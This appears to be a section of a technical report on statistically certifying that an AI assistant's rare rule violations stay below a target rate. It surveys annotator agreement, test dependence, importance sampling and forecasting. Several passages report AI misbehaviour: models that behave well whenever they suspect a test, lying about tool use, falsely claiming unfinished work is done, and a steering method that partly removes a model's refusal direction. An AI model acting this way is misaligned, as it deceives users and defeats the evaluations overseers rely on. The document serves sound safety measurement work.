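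Annotators agree less on cases near the boundary of a rule. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.55 on 225 prompts drawn from cases that a strong safety classifier had got wrong. The annotators used a four-point scale, and most of their disagreements were between neighboring points. Boundary cases remain hard even when annotators can see the written rule. *BabelSafe* (2026) gave each of ten annotators the relevant rule and asked whether a response broke it. On responses written to lie near the boundary, individual answers matched the dataset's label only 72.6% of the time. A language model produced that label, so some of the mismatches may be the model's errors.

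If two readers are equally accurate, make independent mistakes, and agree on 88.9% of items, each is right about 94% of the time. A 6% false-alarm rate would produce 1,800 false alarms in 30,000 harmless conversations. Ordinary refund conversations are much easier to judge than benchmark items, so the real rate should be far lower. But the certificate depends on whether readers wrongly flag 1 in 1,000 harmless conversations or 1 in 300,000, and a few hundred items are too few to distinguish those rates.

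Measuring kappa on ordinary traffic doesn't help much either. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) warns that kappa can be low or unstable when nearly all labels are the same, even if the raters usually match. Suppose two readers go through 30,000 conversations that contain three violations. Both find all three, and each raises 30 false alarms that the other doesn't. They agree on 99.8% of conversations, yet their kappa is only 0.09.

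### Rules with more than one reading

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three causes of disagreement between annotators: mistakes in understanding or performing the task, different interpretations of vague wording, and different values. Better training helps with the first, but the second calls for a clearer rule and the third for a decision about whose view should count. The usual remedy, a majority vote, treats all three as noise. The paper instead fits a simple model to each annotator's past labels to show which features of a text lead that person to call it unsafe. This can reveal differences in interpretation without asking annotators to explain themselves, but it requires enough unsafe labels to fit the model, and a nearly clean sample has almost none.

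The refund rule has a gap of this kind. Suppose the company has approved a refund but not sent it, and the assistant writes "your refund is on its way." A strict reader would call this a false notice, but a lenient reader would not. If this happens in 1 of 2,000 conversations and the assistant does nothing else wrong, its violation rate is five times the target on the strict reading and zero on the lenient one. If all readers are lenient, 30,000 clean labels certify that the assistant meets the target on the lenient reading, but even a million more would provide no evidence about its violation rate on the strict one.

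*NL-PAC* (Anahtarci, 2026) proves a general limit on labels from a language model. Suppose an instruction has two readings that give different labels on a share D of inputs, and the model's labels look the same whichever reading the instruction's author intended. Any classifier trained on those labels must be wrong about each of these inputs under one reading or the other. Its two error rates therefore sum to at least D, so one of them is at least D/2, however many labels there are. Likewise, the two readings in the refund example give rates that differ by 1 in 2,000, so any single figure is off by at least 1 in 4,000 under one of them, which is 2.5 times the target.

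Anahtarci also shows how to measure this floor without human labels. An input counts as ambiguous if the model gives at least two labels a probability above a chosen threshold. In a test of the small model Qwen 2.5-3B on a content moderation task, 29 of 100 inputs were ambiguous at a threshold of 0.2. After accounting for sampling error, Anahtarci certifies a floor of 8.4% at 90% confidence. Two control tasks with exact rules gave a floor of zero, as expected.

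The result only describes how one model interprets one prompt, though, not how people interpret a rule. A paraphrase of the same moderation instruction also gave a floor of zero because the model put nearly all its probability on one label, so a floor of zero is not evidence that a rule is clear. Anahtarci then tested whether the 8.4% could apply to two written-out interpretations of the instruction. The theorem allowed a gap of up to 0.49, nearly the largest possible, so the result did not apply to them. The method is also too coarse for rare violations, because its formula needs about 150 million inputs to detect ambiguity that affects 1 in 10,000 of them. Anahtarci notes, however, that other bounds are much tighter when ambiguity is rare.

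The proof is more useful than the measurement because it shows what could lower the floor: a clearer rule, labels that reveal which reading applies, or a different model or prompt. With human readers, the developer can settle the rule in writing before the count begins and let them answer "cannot tell." *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a content moderation benchmark, has such an option, "underdetermined," for cases where missing context could change the outcome. In the refund example, readers would answer "cannot tell" for about 15 of 30,000 conversations. Treating these as violations keeps the certificate sound, and once the company has decided what "on its way" means, people need to reread only those 15.

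### Repeated rollouts on the same prompts

Even with perfect labels, 30,000 rollouts may not be 30,000 independent trials. Suppose the developer has 1,500 customer messages, runs the assistant 20 times on each and finds no violations. If every run has the same chance of failing whatever the message, the 30,000 clean labels support an upper limit of 0.01% on the violation rate. If the message alone decides the outcome, the other 19 runs on each message only repeat the first, so the developer effectively has 1,500 clean labels and the limit is 0.2%.

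Real assistants can fall anywhere between these extremes. Suppose a few messages are bad, and each run on a bad message fails with probability v. All 20 runs on a bad message are clean with probability (1 − v)^20, so the test can miss bad messages when v is small. But such messages add little to the overall rate. The table gives the 95% limit for several values of v.

| Chance that a run on a bad message fails | Limit after 1,500 × 20 clean runs | Independent labels that would give the same limit |
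|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 500 | 1,500 |
| 50% | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 4,400 | 13,200 |
| 1% | 1 in 9,100 | 27,300 |

The developer rarely knows v, and clean results give no information about it. A guarantee that holds for every pattern of failures must therefore use the worst case, which is always the first row. For a given overall rate p, the chance that 20 runs on a random message are all clean is highest when some messages always fail and the rest never do. That chance is 1 − p, the same as for a single run, so without further assumptions the 28,500 extra labels do not improve the certificate.

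If people are going to label 30,000 rollouts, the developer should draw 30,000 different messages at random and run each once, so that every label counts as a separate trial. Repeated runs are useful for studying a suspicious message or when the developer cannot obtain more messages.

### When further clean results stop helping

An assessor may suspect that test results depend on one another without knowing how. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, build this doubt into conservative Bayesian inference. They use a model with two unknowns: the failure rate p and the probability λ that one failure is followed by another. The probability of n clean runs is

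(1 − p) · (1 − (1 − λ)p/(1 − p))^(n−1).

When λ = p, the runs are independent and the probability of passing is (1 − p)^n. When λ = 1, the first run's outcome determines all the others, so the probability is 1 − p for every n. In that case, a system that fails slightly more than once in 10,000 runs on average passes a test of any length with probability just under 0.9999.

The assessor gives some prior probability to positive dependence, meaning that λ is greater than p. The worst prior consistent with this puts all of that probability on λ = 1 and a failure rate just above the target. Clean runs never count against this possibility, but they slowly count against a good system whose failure rate is low but not zero, because such a system should eventually fail. Confidence therefore rises at first and then falls toward zero.

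Salako and Zhao's *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* extends the result to assessors who can state only a few beliefs. The table applies its formula to the earlier refund example, with 90% prior confidence that the assistant meets its goal and a target of 1 in 10,000. The last two columns include a 1% prior probability of positive dependence.

| Clean labels | Goal of 1 in a million, no doubt about independence | Goal of 1 in a million, 1% doubt | Goal of zero violations, 1% doubt |
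|---|---|---|---|
| 7,500 | 95.0% | 94.4% | 94.5% |
| 30,000 | 99.4% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| 68,000 | 99.99% | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.99% | 97.1% | 98.9% |
| 5,000,000 | over 99.99% | 38% | 98.9% |

The eventual fall in confidence has little practical importance here, since it is slow and begins only after 68,000 labels. The ceiling on confidence matters sooner. An assessor who is certain of independence reaches 99% confidence after about 24,200 clean labels, but one with a 1% doubt about independence never reaches it. If the assessor allows that the assistant may be flawless, confidence no longer falls, but it levels off at about θ/(θ + φ), where θ is the prior confidence in a flawless assistant and φ is the prior probability of positive dependence. With θ at 90%, the assessor cannot reach even 95% confidence if φ is above 4.7%.

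A small doubt about whether tests are independent can greatly raise the upper limit on the failure rate. In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, 100,000 tests without a failure support a failure rate below about 1 in 21,000 at 99% confidence if the tests are independent. With a doubt of 0.35% about independence, the same tests support only a failure rate below 1 in 10.

A few failures can help, because a mixture of failures and successes shows that the first run doesn't decide all the others. Confidence can then approach certainty, though only after many more clean runs. But if the failures are isolated and the assessor believed in positive dependence at least as strongly as in the system's quality, the worst-case confidence stays at zero however long testing continues. The opposite doubt, that a failure makes the next one less likely, has almost no effect on the confidence a clean test gives.

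Labels can be completely dependent even when conversations are drawn at random and labeled once each. Salako and Zhao give two ordinary causes of complete dependence: tests that are all too easy, and a checking procedure that fails to notice failures. Random selection protects against the first but not the second, since readers who all share a misunderstanding would return clean labels whatever the assistant did. More labels from the same readers won't raise the ceiling, so the developer has to find evidence against such causes, for example by planting known violations.

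### Certifying without assuming independence

Dependence also matters inside a rollout when several agents check each other's work. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) ran 6,000 retail and financial tasks through two agents in sequence, both built on the same Mistral model. Fixed code scored each agent. The agents failed 39% and 37% of the tasks. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on 14.6% of tasks, but both failed on 36.3%. When at least one agent failed, both failed 90% of the time.

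Some of this overlap may come from the first agent passing bad work to the second, but the researchers also found strong dependence between agents that worked in parallel. Replacing one agent with a different model reduced the dependence but did not remove it, and it made no consistent difference whether that model came from another company.

Suppose the refund assistant's model writes a false notice in 1 of 100 conversations, and a second copy of the model, acting as a reviewer, also fails in 1 of 100. If their failures overlap as much as in this experiment, customers see a false notice in about 1 of 106 conversations, not the 1 in 10,000 found by multiplying the two rates. Rare failures may overlap less than common ones, but the developer would have to measure that.

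Bhardwaj and colleagues' certificate requires no assumption about how the agents' failures are related. They measure how often each agent succeeds and how often each pair or group of three succeeds together, and they put an exact confidence interval around each rate. A linear program then finds the lowest probability that all agents succeed that is consistent with these intervals. In a test with four agents and 717 tasks, the certified minimum was 24.6% using single agents and pairs, and 41.2% with groups of three added.

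All four agents succeeded on 53.3% of the tasks. Counting these complete successes would certify about 50%, so the linear program is useful only when nobody has run the whole system on the same tasks. A developer who has complete refund conversations is better off labeling those.

Estimating the dependence with a standard statistical model is riskier. In a simulation by Bhardwaj and colleagues, the data matched such a model for each agent and each pair of agents, but not for all three together. The model's 95% lower limit was correct 36% of the time with 250 tasks and 1% of the time with 2,000, because more data narrowed the interval around the wrong value.

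These certificates still assume that the tasks are independent. The researchers also offer an e-process that they describe as needing no independence assumption, which is correct only for the hypothesis it tests: that the chance of success on the next task, given all earlier results, never exceeds a stated level. This is a stronger condition than a low average success rate. In their own counterexample, a single coin flip decides every task, so the average success rate is 50%, but the e-process wrongly certifies a rate above 50% half the time, when it should do so at most 5% of the time.

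Repeated runs on one customer message have the same effect. If the outcome depends only on the message, after one clean run the next 19 are certain to be clean, and a gambler who bets on each of them wins 19 times without learning anything. The gambler can avoid this by betting once per message, after people have labeled all 20 of its runs. That leaves 1,500 bets.

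## Experiments that make violations more frequent

All the plans so far sample the assistant as it is, so nearly every label goes to a harmless conversation. A developer can instead change the inputs or the model until violations are common, label a small sample, and use the results to calculate the original rate.

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) tried this on two simulated agents, one driving a car and one keeping a humanoid body upright. A typical humanoid agent fell in only 1 of 110,000 episodes. The researchers trained a predictor of failures on records from earlier in training, when the agent fell more often, and used it to pick dangerous starting positions. Finding a fall then took about 33 episodes, roughly 3,100 times fewer than with random starts. Estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% confidence, took 15,000 episodes instead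 of 510,000, only 34 times fewer. For the driving agent, finding a failure took 198 times fewer episodes, and estimating the rate took 14 times fewer. Estimation benefits less because it has to cover every kind of failure in the right proportion, whereas a search can stop at the first failure. The method assumes that weaker agents from earlier in training fail in similar ways to the final one. The simulator detected all the failures, so no human had to label them.

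Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) did use human labels in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, a study by the AI safety group Redwood Research. A language model continued stories by one sentence, and a classifier had to block any continuation that injured a character. Contractors labeled about 392,500 story snippets, including a test sample of 100,033 that were not selected for injuries. Two people judged each test snippet and a third settled disagreements. They found 2,447 injuries. Each of four classifiers missed two or three of these, while blocking about a quarter of the harmless snippets. The researchers also trained classifiers on failures that people had deliberately searched for. With a tool that suggested word changes, contractors took 26 minutes to get an injury past the final classifier, compared with 13 minutes for the original. The test sample did not show this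 difference, because each of the two classifiers missed two injuries.

Those 200,000 or more labels certify only a modest limit. The classifier let through about 73,000 of the test snippets, including two with injuries, so the exact 95% upper limit on the share of these that contain an injury is about 1 in 11,600. That limit may not hold for the finished system, because that system tries again after each blocked sentence, which gives more weight to stories where the classifier blocks a lot. Ziegler and colleagues call random sampling at this level of reliability very expensive and suggest that later work borrow methods for estimating rare events.

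### Importance sampling

The main such method is *importance sampling*. Let P(x) be the probability that the assistant produces rollout x, and let Q(x) be the probability that an altered version, called the *proposal*, produces it. The developer draws n rollouts from the proposal and people label them, with H(x) equal to 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. The estimate of the violation rate is

p̂ = (1/n) Σ H(x) · P(x)/Q(x).

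The ratio P(x)/Q(x) is the rollout's weight. If the proposal produces a particular false refund notice 2,000 times as often as the assistant does, that notice counts as 1/2,000 of a violation. The estimate is right on average as long as the proposal can produce every violation the assistant can.

The ideal proposal produces only violations, in the same proportions as the assistant:

Q*(x) = P(x) · H(x)/p.

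Every rollout then has a weight of p, so a single rollout would be enough to find p. Building this proposal requires already knowing p and every possible violation, but a developer can try to approximate it. Suppose the assistant breaks the rule in 1 of 10,000 conversations, and the altered version makes every false notice 2,000 times as likely, so one conversation in five contains one. With 500 labels, the standard error is about 9% of the true rate. A random sample would need 1.25 million labels for the same precision.

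Suppose the assistant makes two kinds of false notice equally often, one after long disputes and one when a customer has two similar orders. The altered version makes the dispute errors common but produces the two-order errors in only 1 of 100,000 conversations, a fifth as often as the assistant does. A batch of 500 labels then contains no two-order errors 99.5% of the time, and the estimate comes out near 1 in 20,000, half the true rate. In the other 0.5% of batches, a two-order error appears with a weight of 5 and raises the estimate to about 1 in 100, a hundred times the true rate. The average over all batches is correct only because of these rare overestimates. A developer with one batch will almost always see the low figure, and the standard error calculated from that batch will not show that the figure is too low.

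If half of the batch comes from the original assistant, no weight can exceed 2, which removes the extreme overestimates. But the developer will still usually miss the two-order errors, because 250 ordinary conversations rarely contain any violation.

### Steering a model toward harmful answers

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* applied importance sampling to five open-weight chat models and 313 harmful requests. To build a proposal, Angell and colleagues compared each model's internal activations on harmful and harmless requests. The average difference gives a direction associated with refusing. Partly removing this direction while the model writes makes harmful answers more common. Two other settings keep the proposal close to the original model. One mixes in the original's probabilities for each word, and the other switches back to the original after the opening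 words. The researchers used a tenth of the requests to choose one combination of settings for each model.

For comparison, the researchers generated 10,000 answers to every request from each unaltered model, about 15.7 million in total, and had a judge model score them. With 1,000 answers per request from the proposal, most estimates were close to these brute-force counts. The researchers reported that their method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers overall, and they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. In a smaller test on sycophancy and made-up facts, the reduction was largest where the behavior was rarest.

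The comparison leaves out every request for which the brute-force count was zero. For the model Olmo-3-7B, only 17.9% of requests produced a harmful answer in 10,000 attempts, so agreement was not tested for the rest. For Phi-4, the comparison covers about a quarter of the requests. The counts are also imprecise near the bottom of their range. One harmful answer in 10,000 is compatible with any probability from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. Some estimates are far too low to check by counting, such as 5 in a trillion for one request to Phi-4.

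Each estimate also applies to one exact wording. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 requests. Phi-4's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer was about 1 in a million for a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but 19% for one paraphrase of it.

### Forecasting from the worst queries

With estimates for many individual queries, a developer can forecast how bad the worst query in deployment will be. Let F(τ) be the share of queries on which the probability of harm is at most τ. The chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

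1 − F(τ)^n.

Suppose 5 of 1,000 random customer messages each give the refund assistant more than a 1% chance of sending a false notice. The chance that the next 1,000 messages include at least one such message is 1 − 0.995^1,000, or 99.3%.

The formula can't extrapolate beyond the worst query in the sample. If no message exceeded 10%, the measured value of F(10%) is 1, and the forecast is zero for any number of new messages. According to extreme value theory, the largest value in a big sample follows one of three families of distributions under broad conditions, so a developer can fit a curve to the worst queries and extend it beyond them.

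Jones and colleagues made forecasts of this kind in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). According to Angell and colleagues, Jones's team thought that measuring each query's probability of harm by sampling would take too much computation, so they used the probability of one fixed harmful text instead. This substitute could work poorly for the refund rule, because an assistant can phrase a false notice in thousands of ways.

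Angell and colleagues used their own importance-sampling estimates instead. They split 7,725 paraphrases at random and made forecasts from 30% of them, and the forecasts matched the remaining 70% well. But all the paraphrases came from 309 requests, so most requests probably had versions in both parts, whereas a refund assistant's future customers will bring new problems as well as new wordings.

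A forecast of the worst case also can't replace an upper limit on the average violation rate. If an assistant fails once in 5,000 attempts on every message, no single message looks alarming, but the violation rate is twice the target of 1 in 10,000.

### Extrapolating from a less safe version

Developers often have a less safe version of the model they are testing, for example from before its safety training. *Logit path extrapolation*, a method from May 2026, blends the two versions. Before choosing each word, a language model gives every candidate a score called a logit, and the blend uses a weighted average of the two versions' logits. The developer measures the violation rates of several blends that break the rule often, but less than half the time. On a logarithmic scale, these rates decrease roughly in a straight line as the blend approaches the safer model. Extending the line to the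 safer model gives an estimate of its violation rate.

In a test on Qwen 3 4B, this method took up to 30 times fewer rollouts than plain sampling. But the task was only to distinguish harmful requests that the model would comply with at least once in 100,000 rollouts from those it would never comply with. A method can put requests in the right order even if all its estimates are ten times too high, so this result is little evidence of how accurately the method measures a rate.

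Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, need labels for only one batch of rollouts. Their main example is a version of Qwen3-8B that they trained to write code that compares secret passwords safely. It fails when it writes an ordinary equality test, because the time this test takes can reveal information about the secret.

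ALE first amplifies the failure by reversing what the training did. Let P_M be the probability of the next word, or part of a word, in the model before training, and P_N the same probability after training. The amplified model uses

log P_α = log P_M + α · (log P_M − log P_N) − a normalizing term.

Setting α to −1 gives the trained model, and setting it to 0 gives the model before training. Positive values move the model further away from the trained one, toward the behavior that training suppressed.

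The next step is to select a value of α without using any labels. The method samples outputs at many values of α and measures how far the amplified model's output has moved from that of the model before training. These measurements are used to estimate the α at which failures are common but the line has not yet begun to bend, as it must when the failure rate approaches 100%. In the password example, the selected value was α = 4.5.

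A program then labeled 1,024 rollouts at that value and found 124 failures, a rate of 12%. To extend a line from this point, the method also needs its slope, which it gets from the failures themselves. The failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all failing texts. The slope of its logarithm is therefore the average, over sampled failures, of how fast each text's log-probability rises with α. The two models' word probabilities are enough to calculate this. If α* is the value chosen for the batch, the estimated rate at another value β is

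P(β) = P(α*) · e^(slope · (β − α*)).

Small errors in the slope matter because the trained model lies 5.5 steps from α = 4.5. If the slope were 1.6, for example, the failure rate would fall from 12% to about 1 in 55,000, and a 10% error in the slope would change the result by a factor of 2.4. A bend in the line could change the result just as much, and a batch taken at one end cannot rule that out.

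Reichherzer and colleagues compared ALE with direct counts for 41 targets, each a version of the model on a particular coding task. The lowest rates were a few in 100,000. ALE's estimate was within a factor of three of the direct count for 37 targets, and its typical error was a factor of about 1.4. Fitting a line to four smaller batches, as logit path extrapolation does, gave a typical error of a factor of 2.1 with the same number of labels. In a related comparison, plain sampling with 1,024 rollouts found no failures for 30 of 49 targets.

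Two of the four large misses were on complete functions, with one estimate about an eighth of the count and the other five times too high. Importance sampling from the same batches did much worse on some of these functions, with estimates ranging from 0.013 to 11 times the count. Its worst errors came where the amplified model rarely or never wrote the kinds of failure that the trained model produced, as with the two-order errors in the refund example. When the amplified model wrote those kinds of failure, importance sampling was usually more accurate than ALE's line. The researchers could tell these cases apart only by looking at the failures in the direct counts, and a developer using the method would not have those counts.

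The success rate of 37 out of 41 also depends partly on which cases were counted. The comparison includes only targets with at least five failures in the direct count. ALE gives no estimate when more than half of the amplified batch fails, but the researchers added this rule after they had the direct count for one such case. Without the rule, ALE's two estimates for that case would have been 11 and 71 times too high.

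One of the coding tasks shows why it matters who labels the outputs. The model had to read a file without running any code hidden in it. In 150,000 direct rollouts, two trained versions failed the security test 13 times. All 13 programs used the safe reading function but mishandled the error it raised, so the test counted them as security failures even though none showed unsafe reading. A person applying the rule might have found no violations. For one of these versions, ALE's estimate was 0.86 times the direct count, but the agreement may be a coincidence, because none of the programs behind that count appeared among the amplified failures.

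### Sampling where failures cluster

All the methods for language models described so far need access to the model's weights or its word probabilities. The method in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) changes only the inputs, so it also works on models available only through a company's interface. The researchers replaced the names and numbers in school mathematics problems with variables, which gave about 100,000 versions of each problem. A program compared each answer with the known solution.

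The failures clustered strongly around particular numbers. On a problem about juggling balls, 82% of the failures by OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b occurred when one fraction was 2/7. On another problem, 81% of the failures by Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite occurred when an area was 35, and the model repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong.

To exploit this, Kim and colleagues use the *cross-entropy method*. It starts by drawing every value of each variable equally often. After each of ten rounds, it raises the probability of the values that appeared in failures. It then mixes the result with the original distribution, so that no input becomes too rare, and corrects the final estimate with importance weights. These weights depend only on how often each input was drawn, so the method doesn't need the model's own probabilities.

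The largest saving was 156-fold, for Gemini on the problem with the area of 35, when each answer was the majority of 16 attempts. With 8 attempts per answer the saving was less than 3-fold, and with 4 there was almost none. Majority voting removes random slips but leaves the mistakes that particular inputs cause, so failures become more concentrated on those inputs. For the other combinations of model and problem, the savings ranged from about 1-fold to 17-fold.

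Most of these failure rates were well above 1 in 100,000, the rate that "five nines" refers to. When a model never failed in a million samples, Kim and colleagues used the ordinary exact limit for a sample with no failures. They also report savings only for settings in which their 99% confidence intervals contained the true rate about 99% of the time. They checked this against a reference value from a billion resampled answers, which a developer facing an unknown rate could not obtain.

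The refund assistant's developer could use the same idea by sampling more conversations with long disputes and giving each one less weight. This is similar to sampling by judge score and has the same weakness with violations outside the suspected cluster. The developer would also need to measure how common long disputes are in normal traffic from its logs, whereas a mathematics template gives such frequencies exactly.

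### Estimating without finding a violation

All of these methods need some violations in the altered sample. The Alignment Research Center is looking for ways to estimate a violation rate without finding any violations. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared this idea with importance sampling on very small language models of one, two and four layers. The rare event was a model choosing one particular word, or part of a word, after random input such as a string of English words. To get the true probabilities, which lay between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, they ran about 4.3 billion inputs for each model and type of input, but they allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

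Their two importance sampling methods calculate how changing each part of the input would affect the target word's score, then favor inputs that raise it. The alternative, *activation extrapolation*, uses random runs instead of searching for such inputs. Its better version splits the model's final internal activations from each run into two parts and treats the parts as independent. Combining every first part with every second part turns 65,536 runs into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The target word can get the highest score in some of these even if it never did in a real run.

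Both importance sampling methods were more accurate than activation extrapolation, which was better than plain sampling. All the scores somewhat overstate how accurate the methods would be in practice, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's output with a formula fitted to the known probabilities of other target words. A developer would have no known probabilities to fit.

They still argue for using a model's internals, because a search for bad inputs can fail completely. Suppose a model computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code that nobody can feasibly reverse. Finding an input that produces one particular code would be hopeless, but the probability of getting that code is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random.

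The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) focuses mainly on AI systems that behave well whenever they suspect a test. Testers might never find an input that makes such a system misbehave, but its internals could show that it would do so under some conditions. In one example, a catastrophe requires 20 internal features to be strongly active at once. If each is strongly active 1% of the time, independently of the others, the probability of a catastrophe is 10^−40.

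As with the milestones, a shared cause would break the independence assumption, and the probability could then be as high as 1%. A system's decision to misbehave might well be such a cause. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that its methods had not yet beaten importance sampling in experiments. The methods also require an automatic detector that recognizes a catastrophe, and for the refund rule this would be another judge model whose miss rate is unknown.

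### From an estimate to a certificate

Only Ziegler and colleagues had people judge ordinary outputs, and they used plain random sampling. The studies that reached the lowest rates used events that a program can recognize.

| Study | What judged the rollouts | What the method needs | Lowest rates compared with direct counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | A simulator | Records of weaker agents | About 1 in 110,000 |
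| Ziegler and colleagues | People | Random samples | About 1 in 36,000 |
| Angell and colleagues | Judge models | Model weights | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Reichherzer and colleagues | Code checkers and tests | Word probabilities from two versions | A few in 100,000 |
| Kim and colleagues | Known answers | Inputs with known frequencies | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Wu and Hilton | The model's top-ranked word | Model weights and a formula for the inputs | 1 in a billion |

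Human labels would bring back the problem of false alarms. In the refund example with 500 labels, a conversation that really contains a false notice has a weight of 1/2,000. A harmless conversation has a weight of about 1.25, because the altered assistant produces such conversations slightly less often than the original. If a reader wrongly flags one harmless conversation, the estimate rises by 0.0025, which is 25 times the target rate. The developer should therefore have people recheck every flagged conversation with a large weight rather than discard it, because it could be a real violation that the altered assistant rarely produces.

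ALE is less sensitive to false alarms because it measures a rate of about 12%. In the illustration with a slope of 1.6, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would raise the final estimate by about 8%. Labeling 1,024 conversations would take about 34 hours, compared with 1,000 hours for the zero-failure test. But the published tests used a fixed prompt for each coding task, and nobody has shown that the line stays straight for an average over thousands of different customer messages.

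Even an accurate estimate does not guarantee an upper limit on the violation rate, whichever altered version of the assistant people sample. Everything that might happen in a conversation can be divided into 10,000 groups that the original assistant produces equally often. The altered version's probabilities for these groups must also add up to one, so it produces at least one group no more often than the original does. If that group contains all the violations, people still need about 30,000 clean labels to rule out a violation rate of 1 in 10,000, whichever version they sample.

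To certify the rate with fewer labels, the developer needs a reason to believe that every kind of violation is more common in the altered version. If each kind became at least 100 times as likely, 300 clean labels on the altered version would be enough. Showing this by experiment requires a representative sample of the assistant's own violations, and the lack of such a sample also prevents a developer from measuring how many violations a judge model misses.

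The estimates are still useful for deciding which version to certify and how many labels to buy. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of their humanoid agent. After 500,000 random episodes, 36 versions had never failed, so random testing could not rank them. With targeted testing, they picked a version that was more than three times as reliable as the one random testing would choose on average. For the refund assistant, suppose the developer uses a batch of 1,024 labels to estimate a violation rate of about 1 in 100,000. The developer could then choose the plan that takes 47,400 random labels and allows one violation. If the estimate is 1 in 20,000, the assistant would probably fail under that plan, and the developer would do better to improve the assistant first.

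## Evidence from deployed systems

Most of the experiments so far checked one estimate against another from the same test setup. With a deployed system, a developer can forecast a rate before release and then measure it with real users.

### Replaying real conversations with a new model

OpenAI's deployment simulation forecasts how often a new ChatGPT model will misbehave after release. Williams and colleagues picked random user messages from conversations with an older model, kept each conversation up to that message, and had the new model write the next reply. A judge model then checked the reply for 20 kinds of misbehavior. Eleven were forbidden content, such as harassment or extremism, and the other nine included lying about tools and claiming to have finished work the model had not done. The share of replies flagged by the judge was the forecast. After release, the researchers ran the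 same judge on real traffic. They simulated only one reply per conversation because simulating several had not noticeably improved the forecasts in early trials.

OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. Across three releases, the rate of some kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that had caused trouble before. In the remaining case, the simulation predicted less forbidden sexual content from GPT-5.2, but the rate rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000.

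Only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4, the one model for which the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the outcomes. A developer also can't know in advance which rates will change a lot. Over all 27 comparisons, including the small changes, the simulation got the direction right 20 times and the usual test 16 times.

The simulation did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer in 11 of 20 categories: 8 of the 11 where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but only 3 of the other 9. It did slightly worse than assuming no change on the overall score the researchers had registered, which penalizes a forecast more the less probable it makes the observed counts.

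Two corrections weakened the evidence for the simulation. After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found they had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which had made the no-change forecast look worse than it was. They also fixed an error that had weakened the forecasts from the usual test. The simulation still beat those forecasts, but the p-value rose from 0.006 to 0.047, and the researchers say this result no longer counts as confirmation.

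The table shows some of the GPT-5.4 forecasts, in flagged replies per 100,000.

| Category | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Claiming unfinished work is done | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
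| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The category closest to the refund rule is claiming that unfinished work is done. The judge flagged it in about 1 of 390 replies, a rate 26 times the refund target.

The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. The real rate was 21 times the forecast. Suppose a forecast for false refund notices had been too low by the same factor. Three flags in 200,000 simulated conversations would give a forecast of about 1.7 per 100,000 and an exact 95% upper limit of 3.9. The developer would have certified a rate below 10 per 100,000, but the real rate would have been 35.

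A larger sample would not have prevented this, because the error came mainly from the simulation. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations, which should have reproduced its real rates, but the rates still differed because the replay environment did not match the real one. Without this mismatch, the largest forecasting error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers attribute the mismatch mainly to a difference in how they generated the replies, which they have since fixed.

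Tools are harder to reproduce, because an agent's next step depends on what a live system returns. For 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools' responses. They gave it the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A model asked to tell real sessions from simulated ones picked the simulated session as the real one 49.5% of the time, almost the 50% expected from guessing. Without these aids, the rate was only 11.6%. A refund assistant would need a simulated payment system. If the simulated payment record is wrong, a conversation can look realistic and still get the wrong label.

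### What the judge's validation leaves open

All these rates count flags from GPT-5, not violations that people confirmed. Williams and colleagues reused graders that OpenAI had validated for its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, but do not report a sensitivity or false-alarm rate for any category.

Accurate forecasts show only that simulated traffic resembles real traffic in whatever the judge detects. They are not evidence that the judge is right. If the judge misses half of all harassment in both simulated and real traffic, the forecast and the outcome will still agree, but both will be half the true rate.

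At GPT-5.4's rate, 700,000 replies contain about 440 harassment flags, which people could check in 15 hours at two minutes each. Checking for misses takes much longer. Even if every flag is correct, people would need to label about 4,700 random unflagged replies, and find no harassment in any of them, to show that the judge catches at least half of all harassment. For extremism, which is rarer, they would need to label about 65,000 and find no violations.

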